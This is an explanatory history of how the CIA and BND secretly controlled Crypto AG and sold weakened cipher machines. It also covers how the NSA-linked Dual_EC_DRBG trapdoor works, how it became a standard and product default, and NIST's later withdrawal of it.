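The first difficulty was that Crypto AG employed good engineers and had not told most of them the company's real purpose. When NSA representatives visited the factory in August 1970, they found that the engineers would improve a machine for virtually any customer who asked.

Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repeatedly made the company's machines more secure. In 1974 he repaired the MCC-314, which encrypted data in bulk, after Austria and Yugoslavia found a weakness that the BND's codebreakers had put in it. He then gave Syria a secure cipher for its CSE-280 voice encryptors, which stopped the NSA from listening to the Syrian army. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in March 1977. The NSA and CIA objected because they feared what an angry former employee might reveal, and the NSA secretly tried to find him another job. Frutiger did go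 to the Swiss police that year. His statement to them supports his later claim that he knew who owned the company, but not his claim that he chose to leave.

Egypt complained about the T-450, a teleprinter encryptor, in the autumn of 1978. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know the agencies were involved, designed a fix that the NSA could not break. The NSA's Dave Frasier designed another that was stronger than the original but still breakable. After an internal argument, Egypt received Frasier's version.

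In February 1979 Spörndli found a more serious problem in the HC-500 series, the company's main product, with more than 1,700 sold. Jenks had designed its cipher to last at least 20 years, but the series had been on sale for less than two. Spörndli showed that anyone who knew 100 characters of a message could break the cipher, and Frasier again produced a replacement. The Argentine navy discovered the flaw itself in June and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Argentina's military rulers were known for throwing opponents out of aircraft, and Wagner was afraid they would do it to him. He immediately offered them the new cipher. They accepted, but also wanted to know how to break neighbouring countries' machines, and made him promise not to tell those countries about the flaw.

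Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined in 1978, broke the revised HC-500 cipher as well. Spörndli later told the Post, in an interview quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, that the algorithms "always looked fishy". Caflisch later designed a cipher for a new machine, the HC-740, that the NSA could not break. The NSA had a weaker chip ready too late to stop the first 50 machines, and the agencies let those sales proceed because the buyers were banks.

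Kjell Ove Widman, the mathematician who arrived around 1980, handled such problems much better because he understood them and knew why they were there. He freely admitted to customers that the HC-500 cipher was weak, explained that it predated him, and offered them a new one. His version, released in 1981, resisted the kind of attack Spörndli had found, but the agencies could read it just as easily. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, Widman argued that Datotek would never get an export licence, which he could say with confidence because the NSA would block it.

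Widman's hardest case was Argentina, whose officers learned after the Falklands War that their enemies had been reading their messages. He blamed their voice scramblers, which used older analogue technology and really were insecure, and assured them that nobody had broken the HC-500. After a long debate, they believed him and kept buying from Crypto AG.

The second requirement in the CIA history explains why these meetings went so well. A weakness that a customer found usually looked like an engineering mistake. The customer would naturally ask the manufacturer to fix it, and the fix gave the agencies a chance to install another weakness that was harder to find. A prompt repair probably also made the company seem honest. By the late 1980s the NSA knew that hiding new weaknesses would get harder. Its weak ciphers had to withstand scrutiny from academics, and foreign governments were learning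 more about cryptography from a widespread public debate.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, flew to Tehran on 14 March 1992 for a six-day trip. On 31 March the Swiss embassy told the company that Iran had arrested him. The Iranians accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol, but never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA concluded that Iran probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested over the murder of a former prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar. Bühler could not have confessed the agencies' involvement because he did not know about it.

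Bühler came home in January 1993 after the BND paid for his release. He felt that the company had done too little to free him, and he began telling journalists that it rigged its machines. The company fired him in March, although the agencies would have preferred to keep him close. He contacted Frutiger and many other colleagues, and in March 1994 he said, correctly, on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company. The journalist Res Strehle published a book about the case the same year. Crypto AG paid Bühler 250,000 francs to settle and obtained an order barring him from speaking.

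The Swiss federal police reopened their inquiries in 1994. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the firm, but only two could describe any tampering, and the rest had just heard rumours. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by German money, but they could not establish who owned the company and closed the investigation in May 1995. Two years later, at the company's request, they sent it a letter summarising their findings.

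### Why the press reports did not end sales

Suspicion had been public since 1982, when James Bamford's book *The Puzzle Palace* drew on letters between Friedman and Hagelin that Bamford had found in a library in Virginia. According to the National Security Archive, the American government argued that the letters had been released by mistake. On 10 December 1995, the Baltimore Sun named Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer who had visited the factory as a supposed consultant, and described the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola that listed her as an attendee. Crypto AG's chief executive, Michael Grupe, blamed disgruntled employees and dismissed the rest as "pure invention". Der Spiegel published a similar story in 1996.

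Yet the company kept selling its machines. Schneier (2008), in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, cited a company prospectus claiming customers in 130 countries. He added, "We don't know the truth here". In 2020 he wrote that people had long known about the backdoors. Both remarks were reasonable, since many people had believed the story for years but few could have proved it.

Sales probably survived mainly because the accusations were unproven. The accusers were mostly former employees with a grievance, the company denied everything, the police had found nothing conclusive and the machines passed their tests. Changing supplier was also expensive, and several of the alternatives belonged to the same agencies or cooperated with them. Some customers may have cared mainly about their neighbours, against whom a Crypto AG machine still offered some protection. Iraq had a more reliable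 solution because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, but few customers had the experts to do that. The company may still have lost some business because of the reports, though it is hard to separate their effect from that of a recession and the spread of cheap encryption software.

The disclosures of 11 February 2020 were different because the evidence came from the agencies' own documents. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reports that American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. More than a dozen countries were still using the company's products.

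### What Swiss intelligence knew

The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation opened an inquiry two days later. It interviewed 32 current and former officials and found the most useful files in a wartime command bunker, where the intelligence service kept its most sensitive papers. It had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found that some details about Switzerland were wrong.

The committee's most important finding was that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported weak machines. Only the head of the service and one or two others knew the secret, although some press accounts say that the government knew. When the federal police investigated in 1994, the service told them it had no evidence that foreign intelligence was behind the firm. The committee concluded that the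 service had no right to put its own interests above a police inquiry without asking politicians.

The service kept quiet because it wanted to read the messages too. At first it collected customer lists and technical details of the weak ciphers by itself. After it became a civilian agency in 2001, it did so with American consent. According to Swissinfo, the intelligence was especially useful when Libya was holding Swiss hostages. Knowing how the ciphers were weakened also helped the Swiss check their own equipment. The committee found no sign that Crypto AG had ever sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, but another Swiss firm had. Two weeks after the report came out, Swiss television identified Omnisec as a second CIA-controlled company. The committee thought that the ability to check a machine's security was inseparable from the ability to exploit its weaknesses, and that Switzerland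 needed both.

Successive defence ministers did not know the truth about Crypto AG. According to the CIA history, Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on the company's board, learned it in 1994 and told Kaspar Villiger, then defence minister. Swissinfo's *Ex-cabinet members had knowledge of Crypto business dealings, say papers* relays press reports that archived documents named at least two former ministers. Stucky denied knowing, and Villiger did not remember being told about the owners. The committee could not establish what the two men discussed, but it found a 1994 briefing in which the intelligence service kept the truth from Villiger. In 2017 the service's director refused even to accept a written note on the subject. The defence minister heard about it in August 2019, after the service learned that journalists were investigating.

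The committee itself had not known, although it had asked about the firm in 1994 and about encryption in 2007 and 2009. It concluded that the cooperation with the Americans had been legal but that ministers should have known of it, and that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. Experts quoted by Swissinfo disagree about whether Swiss neutrality was violated. Oliver Diggelmann, a lawyer, sees a clear violation, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks it depends on whether the authorities knew. Some questions may never be settled, because the intelligence service destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014.

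### The successor firms

The government's response mainly affected companies that had bought parts of Crypto AG in 2018. On 20 December 2019, before the story broke, the economics minister had the companies' general export licences suspended without giving a reason. One of the licences was 17 days old. The committee found that the ministry wanted to avoid bad publicity and had acted unlawfully. In February 2020, against the advice of the federal prosecutors, the ministry's trade office filed a criminal complaint alleging that Crypto AG had broken export rules. Police seized nearly 400 machines in March, and in June the government postponed all decisions on exports until the criminal case was over.

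Crypto International, which Andreas Linde had bought, depended on those exports. Linde told Miller he had known nothing about the CIA and felt betrayed. In July 2020 the company announced it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees. CyOne, which took over the Swiss business, had closer links to the old company because its chief executive had run Crypto AG for nearly two decades under CIA ownership. CyOne sold only to the Swiss government, which still relied on it for secure encryption.

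## How the Dual_EC_DRBG trapdoor works

Unlike Crypto AG's ciphers, Dual EC can be weak only against someone who knows a secret number, the trapdoor value. The design relies on arithmetic that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse.

### Arithmetic with points

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, much as a clock does with 12. If the prime is 17, the point (5, 1) is on this curve, because the right-hand side is 125 + 10 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the left-hand side is 1² = 1.

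Mathematicians add two points by drawing a straight line through both, finding the other place where it meets the curve, and flipping the sign of that point's y-coordinate. For example, the line through (5, 1) and (6, 3) rises by 2 for every step to the right, so it reaches (10, 11), which is also on the curve. Flipping the sign turns 11 into −11, which is the same as 6 when 17 counts as 0, so the sum is (10, 6). To add a point to itself, they use the line that just touches the curve there.

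Adding a point Q to itself repeatedly produces its multiples 2Q, 3Q and so on. If Q is (5, 1), then 2Q is (6, 3), and the sum in the example is 3Q. On this small curve, 19Q is a special point that acts as zero, and then the sequence repeats.

A computer can calculate even enormous multiples quickly by doubling repeatedly and adding some of the results. It can reach 100Q with six doublings and two additions, since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4. A 78-digit multiplier takes only a few hundred steps.

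Finding the multiplier from Q and a multiple of Q is much harder than computing the multiple, and is called the discrete logarithm problem. On the small curve, anyone can solve it by listing all 19 multiples. Dual EC normally uses P-256, a standard curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points. The best publicly known method for P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly as many as trying every possible 128-bit key.

### The generator

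Dual EC gets its name from two public points on the curve, P and Q. It also keeps a secret number s, called its state, which starts out as the seed. To produce a random number, the generator computes sQ and outputs the x-coordinate. It then computes sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new state. Writing x( ) for "the x-coordinate of", the rules are:

- output = x(sQ)
- next state = x(sP)

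Suppose a generator uses the small curve with Q = (5, 1), P = (10, 6) and a starting state of 5. The point 5Q is (9, 16), so the output is 9. The point 5P is (3, 16), so the next state is 3. The generator then computes 3Q, which is (10, 6), and outputs 10.

An eavesdropper knows the curve, P and Q, and can work out from the 9 that sQ was (9, 16) or its mirror image (9, 1). On a full-sized curve this would not reveal s, because finding s from sQ means solving a discrete logarithm. Without s, the eavesdropper apparently has no way to compute sP and so cannot predict the next output.

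### The trapdoor

There is another way to reach sP, for someone who knows how P and Q are related. Suppose P = dQ for some number d. An attacker who knows d can recover the point sQ from an output and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Both sides contain the same number of copies of Q, so the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, from which the attacker can compute every later output without learning s.

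In the small example d is 3, since 3Q = (10, 6) = P. The attacker sees the output 9 and puts x = 9 into the curve's equation. The right-hand side is 749, which leaves a remainder of 1, so y must be 1 or 16. The attacker picks (9, 16), doubles it to get (7, 11), and adds (9, 16) to get (3, 16). The next state is therefore 3. Since 3Q is (10, 6), the attacker correctly predicts that the next output will be 10. Picking (9, 1) instead would have led to (3, 1), which has the same x-coordinate and gives the same prediction.

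The attacker can predict only later outputs, because they learn that the state is now 3 but not that it used to be 5. To recover an encryption key, an eavesdropper therefore has to see a number that the generator produced before the key. This is often possible because many programs send some of their random numbers openly, to make each connection unique, and use others as secret keys.

### The missing bits

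On P-256, the real generator discards the first 16 bits of the 256-bit x-coordinate and outputs the other 240. The attacker has to try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Only about half of them give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates for sQ. The attacker multiplies each candidate by d, works out what the generator would output next, and compares that with its actual output.

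The small curve shows how this check works. Its x-coordinates fit into five bits. If the generator drops the first bit and the attacker sees 0000, the full number was either 0 or 16, and both are x-coordinates of points on the curve. Multiplying the point by d = 3 gives a next state of 6 in one case and 5 in the other. The next output would then be 0000 or 1001, so the attacker can use it to identify the correct state.

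On P-256, two more bytes of output are usually enough to identify the generator's state. Shumow and Ferguson report in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that 32 bytes identified it in every experiment they ran. But each wrong candidate has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching two bytes, so about 32,768 wrong candidates should produce roughly one false match every two attempts. Later researchers sometimes had two or three candidates left. An attacker can remove the false ones by using a couple of extra bytes or testing them against the rest of the connection.

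An attacker who sees fewer than 30 bytes must also guess the missing ones, each of which multiplies the work by 256. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study of the Juniper firewalls in which an intruder replaced Q, puts the practical minimum at about 26 bytes.

In the version of Dual EC that NIST published in June 2006, an optional feature could block the attack. A program could supply extra data, such as the current time, whenever it asked for random numbers, and the generator combined this data with s before multiplying by P. An attacker who had seen one block of output could work out sP but not s, and so could not predict the output of the next request even after guessing the extra data correctly.

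NIST's revision of March 2007 removed this obstacle. The generator now updated its state once more at the end of each request, replacing s with x(sP), which the attacker can compute. An attacker who could guess the extra data could then continue predicting the output. The official reason for the change was to protect numbers already produced if someone stole the generator's state. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) points out that mixing in new data straight after each output would have given better protection with less computation. It would also have kept the obstacle in place, which makes the revision suspicious, though the drafters may simply have missed the better design.

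### What Certicom and Microsoft researchers found

Brown and Vanstone, of the Canadian cryptography company Certicom, described the trapdoor more than a year before NIST published the standard. Their provisional patent application of 21 January 2005, *Verifiably Trapdoor-Free Elliptic Curve Random Number Generation*, explained that whoever had set the standard might hold a number that would let them work out all later outputs from a single one.

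The application covered ways to prevent the trapdoor and to use it. Brown and Vanstone called the secret number an escrow key. A company could use it to recover files after an employee lost an encryption key, and police could use it for wiretaps. An administrator would only need to log the random numbers that programs send openly. They gave the example of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, in which both sides begin by exchanging such numbers.

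The NSA knew of the trapdoor by early 2006 at the latest. The American patent office refers some applications to defence agencies, which can ask for them to be kept secret. According to *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow*, an NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy for Certicom's application on 2 February 2006. The World Intellectual Property Organization put the full application online that July, a month after NIST issued the standard, but hardly anyone noticed until December 2013. Brown later explained that he had tried to make the possibility of a trapdoor public "at first quietly", expecting that louder publicity from others would lead NIST to withdraw the default points.

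Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, brought the problem to wide attention in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They could not attack the standard Q because they did not know its d. Instead, they picked a secret d at random, used it to make a replacement Q, and confirmed that they could then recover the generator's state from its output. They claimed that the generator's unpredictability depended on a single discrete logarithm, and that nobody outside knew whether the designer already knew its value. In their slides, they stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

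They were right to be cautious, because the trapdoor value exists whether or not anyone intended it to. The number of points on P-256 is prime, so any nonzero point is a multiple of any other. Some d must therefore link P and Q however the designer chose them, but no one can tell from the mathematics alone whether anyone knows d.

A dishonest designer could easily get d. P was already the standard starting point for the curve, so only Q was open to choice. The designer would choose a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and compute d from e. On the small curve, e is 13, since 13P = (5, 1) = Q. The matching d is 3, because 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19, the number of points. An honest designer could have made Q in the same way and destroyed e, and the published Q would look no different.

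Anyone who holds d could prove it by publishing the number, since others could check that dQ equals P. But someone who does not hold d cannot prove that anyone else does. Heninger notes that there is still no proof the standard was backdoored. Evidence about what the NSA did with Q has to come from documents and witnesses.

### Choosing Q so that nobody knows d

The designer could have removed the doubt by choosing Q in a way that others could check. Brown and Vanstone's method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number that nobody can steer towards a chosen value. The designer hashes some text and treats the result as an x-coordinate. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, the designer tries another text. Otherwise the designer calculates y, using the hash to choose between the two possible values, and publishes the text and the point.

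On the small curve, suppose the first hash gives 12. The right-hand side of the equation leaves a remainder of 3, which is not the square of any number modulo 17, so the designer tries again. If the second hash gives 13, the remainder is 15, which is the square of 7 and of 10. If the hash is used to pick 7 as the y-coordinate, Q is the point (13, 7). Anyone can repeat the calculation and see that the designer did not start from a secret multiple of P. To find d on a full-sized curve, the designer would have to solve a discrete logarithm like everyone else.

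The order in which P and Q are chosen also matters, because a designer could make Q honestly from a hash and then cheat by choosing d and publishing P = dQ. In *Elliptic curve random number generation*, the full application that followed their provisional one, Brown and Vanstone (2007) prevent this by including P in the text to be hashed, which shows that P came first. Dual EC's P gives similar assurance because it was publicly known before the generator was designed.

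Other changes would have made the trapdoor useless even to someone who knew d. Shumow and Ferguson suggested creating a new random Q for each generator, or discarding about half of each x-coordinate instead of 16 bits. With 128 bits missing, the attacker would have about 2¹²⁷ candidates to test, which is about as hard as finding d. Discarding that many bits would roughly double the computation needed for the same amount of output, and the generator was already very slow. Brown and Vanstone also proposed hashing each output, which takes little computation and hides the x-coordinate completely.

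The standard explained how users could generate their own points verifiably, but according to *The basic back door*, it advised them to use the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points". It also required the supplied points in any product certified under FIPS 140-2, the American government's standard for cryptographic products. A company that wanted to sell certified Dual EC products therefore had to accept a Q it could not check. John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors at NIST, said in 2013 that nobody had used other points as far as NIST knew, but Juniper had used its own Q.

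### Attacks on real software

Shumow and Ferguson had attacked the generator by itself. It was less clear whether an eavesdropper on the internet would see enough output, in the right order, to do the same. Richard George, technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate until 2011, thought the critics had underestimated the difficulty. In a talk in May 2014, he said he had challenged them to make their own points and recover real data, and added, "No one has done it yet".

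Researchers had done it the month before. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested four widely available software libraries that could use Dual EC for TLS connections. Two were versions of BSAFE, made by the American security company RSA, and both used Dual EC by default. The other two, SChannel in Microsoft Windows and a certified version of the free library OpenSSL, used it only if someone selected it.

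The researchers made their own Q with a known d and put it into each library. For three of the libraries, the source code was not public, so they had to reverse-engineer the software. They then recorded connections and tried to recover the secret keys from the recordings. All the attacks eventually worked, although the researchers had to repair OpenSSL first. The times below are worst cases on a 16-processor cluster, and the OpenSSL times depend on how much the attacker knows about the server.

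| Library and situation | Useful bytes visible | Longest time needed |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31 to 60 | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, using an earlier connection | 28 | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, using one connection | about 30 | 3 hours |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 32 | about 1 second |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only counter known | 32 | 83 minutes |
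| Repaired OpenSSL, neither known | 32 | 83 minutes, doubled for each unknown bit of the counter |

Small programming choices account for most of these differences. A TLS server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, usually along with a session ID of up to 32 bytes. The C version of BSAFE saved leftover output for the next request, so these two values formed one unbroken run that always contained a complete 30-byte block. The Java version did not make its session ID from fresh random output, which left the attacker with only 28 bytes and about 65,000 times as many candidates to test. But it ended every session ID with a fixed string containing RSA's name, so an eavesdropper could identify which connections to attack.

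SChannel produced its secret key before the 28 public bytes. Because the attack can only predict later output, the attacker had to start from an earlier connection or from the session number, part of which SChannel had altered. But SChannel kept using the same key for two hours, so one successful attack exposed every connection that used it. Its programmers had tried to include the extra step from 2007, but the software discarded the result. This made no difference to security because SChannel did not mix in any extra data.

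The certified OpenSSL library could not run Dual EC because a faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. This suggests that nobody had used it, although a company may have fixed the bug privately. Once repaired, OpenSSL was the only library of the four to mix in extra data: the time to the microsecond, a counter and the number that the operating system gives to each running program. The server reveals the time to the second, and an attacker can quickly try all million possible microsecond values. The counter is harder to guess on a server that has been running for a while. Ten unknown bits would raise the longest attack time on the same cluster from 83 minutes to about 59 days.

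An intelligence agency would have far more than 16 processors. Bernstein and colleagues, who also took part in the study, estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of the attacks within a minute. A typical attack used at most about a dollar's worth of electricity, except against OpenSSL. The eavesdropper could also use old recordings, and usually needed only one side of the conversation.

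An attacker could also learn some servers' permanent signing keys and use them to impersonate those servers. These servers prove their identity with a type of digital signature that needs a new secret random number each time, and Checkoway and colleagues showed that predicting one of these numbers reveals the signing key. This contradicts Brown and Vanstone's assurance that an escrow key would reveal only the keys of individual sessions, not anyone's long-term keys.

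It is unclear how many ordinary websites were exposed. The researchers scanned the internet and received usable replies from 21.8 million servers, only 720 of which had the distinctive session numbers of BSAFE's Java version. About 2.7 million appeared to use SChannel, but the scan could not show how many of their owners had switched to Dual EC, and probably few had. It also could not identify servers running the C version of BSAFE, the easiest target, because that version did not produce distinctive session numbers by default. However, an agency interested in a few particular networks would not have needed many vulnerable servers.

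A proposed TLS extension called Extended Random could have made the slower attacks much faster. Both sides would send more random data openly, at least 32 bytes instead of 28, which would cut the attacker's work against the Java version by a factor of about 65,000. The US Department of Defense had asked for the extension, and one of its two authors, Margaret Salter, worked at the NSA. The department's stated reason was that the public values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues found no known attack that came close to exploiting the existing 28 bytes.

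Extended Random never became a standard. The Java version of BSAFE contained disabled code for it, and Checkoway and colleagues found no evidence that RSA had shipped a version with it enabled. But an earlier survey found requests for it in about one connection in 77,000, so some software was using it.

### How long the trapdoor stays exclusive

If the NSA holds d, its NOBUS advantage depends on nobody else having d. To compute d from P and Q, a rival would have to solve a discrete logarithm, and a practical method for doing that would break elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

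The agency's exclusive access would last only as long as that problem stays hard on P-256. This is a deduction from the mathematics, since nobody has computed d for the standard points. Anyone who solved the problem once could read the output of every generator that used those points, including old recorded traffic.

Such a person could also break most elliptic-curve encryption directly, but Dual EC would have exposed other kinds of encryption too, because it generated their keys. The C version of BSAFE used no elliptic curves in its TLS connections except inside the random-number generator. Those connections would have stayed safe after a breakthrough on P-256 if their keys had come from a different generator. Such a breakthrough now seems more likely, because int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) concluded from recent reports that the curve is probably much weaker than cryptographers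 had assumed, although nobody has published an attack.

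## How Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard and a product default

No one can tell from the mathematics of Dual EC whether the NSA knew the trapdoor value, but the committees that standardised the generator left records. NIST released many of their emails, drafts and meeting notes in 2014, and they are still available through its page *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016). The NSA reviewed its own correspondence with NIST before release, so the files may be incomplete.

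### Three committees

Dual EC first appeared in the work of X9, a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) that writes standards for banks. X9 began a standard for random-number generation, X9.82, in 1998 and made little progress for years. According to John Kelsey's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, the project eventually became mainly a US government effort, with NIST and the NSA doing most of the work and Canada's signals intelligence agency helping a little. Dual EC was already in the draft when Kelsey joined NIST and the project in 2003.

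The NSA supplied two generators, one of which was Dual EC, including P and Q. NIST supplied two more and concentrated on those, because its staff understood that kind of design. NIST's version listed only Kelsey and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker as authors and named the NSA's co-authors only in the acknowledgements. Bernstein and colleagues found nothing published at the time that identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. They quote an internal draft in which Kelsey, trying to explain why the generator was secure, wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check the passage.

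Few outsiders could check it either. ANSI charges for its standards and for membership, so university researchers rarely take part. Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA started there to avoid them. That is possible, but X9 had been working on random numbers since 1998, so it was also an obvious place to take a new generator.

The events at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are harder to explain as routine. By the summer of 2003, ISO was well advanced on its own standard, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it, and most comments asked for small corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement, taken from the unfinished ANSI text, with a full description of Dual EC and the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO's 2005 standard included Dual EC.

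NIST began its own version in 2005, partly because X9's documents were closed to the public and academics could not comment on them. It published a draft on 16 December and accepted comments until 1 February 2006. The final standard, Special Publication 800-90, came out that June and included four generators, one of them Dual EC.

### The objections and why they failed

Dual EC was obviously slow. Bernstein and colleagues put it at thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust, who presented it at a NIST workshop in July 2004, argued that it offered "increased assurance" in return, because its security rested on a well-known hard problem. Its slowness may also have protected it from suspicion. Kelsey (2013) recalled in *how could ECC params be subverted & other*, an email to a cryptography mailing list, that he had thought Dual EC was a "really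 weird place to put a backdoor", since hardly anyone seemed likely to use it.

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the designers could instead have generated it the way cryptographers generate standard points, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

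An explicit warning followed in 2005, when Niels Ferguson, who would publicly demonstrate the trapdoor in 2007, reported it to the X9 group. Kelsey's 2013 email places the discussion in 2006 or early 2007, but he wrote it from memory, and both his later reconstruction and the 2014 outside review date it to 2005. The earlier date is therefore more likely, and it means that NIST knew about the possible trapdoor before it published the standard.

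The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already using them needed official validation. It did not object to other users generating their own. Kelsey acknowledges in his slides that the obvious remedy was to replace P and Q with points that anyone could verify. The group kept the original points because at least one vendor had already built them into a product, and it added instructions for generating new ones.

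The last objection came in March 2006, when the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that some outputs of Dual EC were more likely than others. The generator discards only 16 bits of each x-coordinate, too few to even out the outputs. Each output can come from about 32,768 x-coordinates, but the exact number typically varies by about 128 either way, so some outputs turn up roughly 0.4 per cent more often than average. Gjøsteen thought the practical effect modest but unacceptable in a generator whose selling point was its mathematical foundation. In May two researchers in Eindhoven, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, improved his attack and declared the generator insecure.

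Discarding many more bits would have removed nearly all the bias and made the trapdoor useless. The NSA told NIST that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this. Both papers arrived after the comment deadline, but NIST acted on other late comments.

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, blames the outcome on NIST's dependence on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, an inward-looking editing committee that played down criticism and included a champion for Dual EC, and poor record-keeping. In his 2013 email, he also admits to an assumption that made the rest possible, which was that other parts of the government might make mistakes but would not sabotage a standard.

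### How product validation favoured the NSA's points

The instructions for generating new points were nearly useless to a company that wanted government customers, because products validated under FIPS 140-2 had to use the supplied points.

The restriction may have been an oversight. It was already in the ANSI draft of June 2004, and the group left it unchanged when it later added the section on new points. Richard George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive arm at the time, said in his 2014 talk that he had asked for the NSA's points only so that the agency could use them, and had told the committee that others could "put any parameters in that they want". If so, the validation rule defeated his intention. The rule also helped anyone who held the trapdoor value, and the NSA apparently did not ask NIST to relax it.

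Dual EC remained unpopular even though NIST validated implementations of it. GCN (2013), a magazine about government technology, found Dual EC in 66 of the 401 validated implementations on NIST's list, and only six of those 66 offered no other generator. In the other 60, Dual EC did little harm unless someone selected it. An agency that wanted people to use it would therefore care most about which generator a product used by default.

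### The RSA contract

BSAFE, a software library that RSA Security sold to other companies, used Dual EC by default. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. According to the report, RSA's business managers made the decision, not its technical staff.

RSA replied within days. It categorically denied entering a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products, but did not deny that the NSA had paid it. RSA said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could select other generators. It also said it had relied on NIST's judgement when doubts emerged in 2007.

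Both accounts could be true, because RSA could have accepted money for a default setting without knowing what the setting did. But RSA's defence is weaker for some years. It cannot have been following NIST's standard in 2004, because the standard did not exist until 2006. After August 2007 it could read the Microsoft researchers' explanation of the trapdoor, yet it kept Dual EC as the default for six more years. RSA warned developers against the default on 19 September 2013, and Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted the warning that day.

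The early adoption may also have helped the generator get through the committees, which kept the original points partly because a vendor had already built them into products. Kelsey does not name the vendor, so it is unclear whether it was RSA.

### What the leaked documents reveal

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published articles based on documents from Edward Snowden. One document was a budget request for a programme called SIGINT Enabling. According to the request, the programme aimed to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for public-key technology, the branch of cryptography that includes elliptic curves. The programme spent $298.6 million in the 2011 financial year and employed more than 140 people.

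The published budget pages are strong evidence that the NSA deliberately weakened commercial encryption, but weaker evidence about Dual EC, which they do not mention. The programme they describe also covered much more than standards, so the figures don't show how much the agency spent on any one standard.

The link to Dual EC comes from other classified memos described in the Times article. The newspaper reported that they "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. It also reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on ISO, an effort the agency privately called "a challenge in finesse". Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) points out that the first reports did not name the standard and that the Times did so only later, but the description fits no other standard.

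Readers still have to trust the newspaper's summary of those memos. Its account does not establish that the agency kept the trapdoor value or used it to read anyone's messages. Kelsey, writing five days after the first articles, knew of no "hard proof" and warned that leaked documents might not be authentic. Even so, he thought a backdoor was now "the way to bet".

### NIST's withdrawal and reforms

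NIST had refused to withdraw Dual EC in 2007. It told the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had advised people not to use the generator, that it had no evidence anyone had or would ever have the secret numbers. In September 2013, NIST took only a few days to reopen the standard for comment and strongly advise against using the generator. NIST (2014) announced in April that it had dropped Dual EC from the draft of a revised standard. It was still completing the removal in early 2015.

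NIST also asked an advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven outside experts, whose individual reports appear with the committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and deferred to the NSA. He thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST had honestly believed there was none.

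Felten credits a NIST staff member with the best diagnosis. NIST had asked whether it thought Dual EC contained a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one. NIST could have answered the second question from the mathematics, but the answer to the first depended on the NSA's honesty, which NIST could not check.

The experts could judge NIST better than they could judge the NSA. NIST gave them documents and candid briefings, but the NSA sent nobody to the main meeting, and its review of the correspondence delayed some of the files. NIST had also not conducted its own formal investigation. Felten was therefore inferring the NSA's intentions as an informed outsider.

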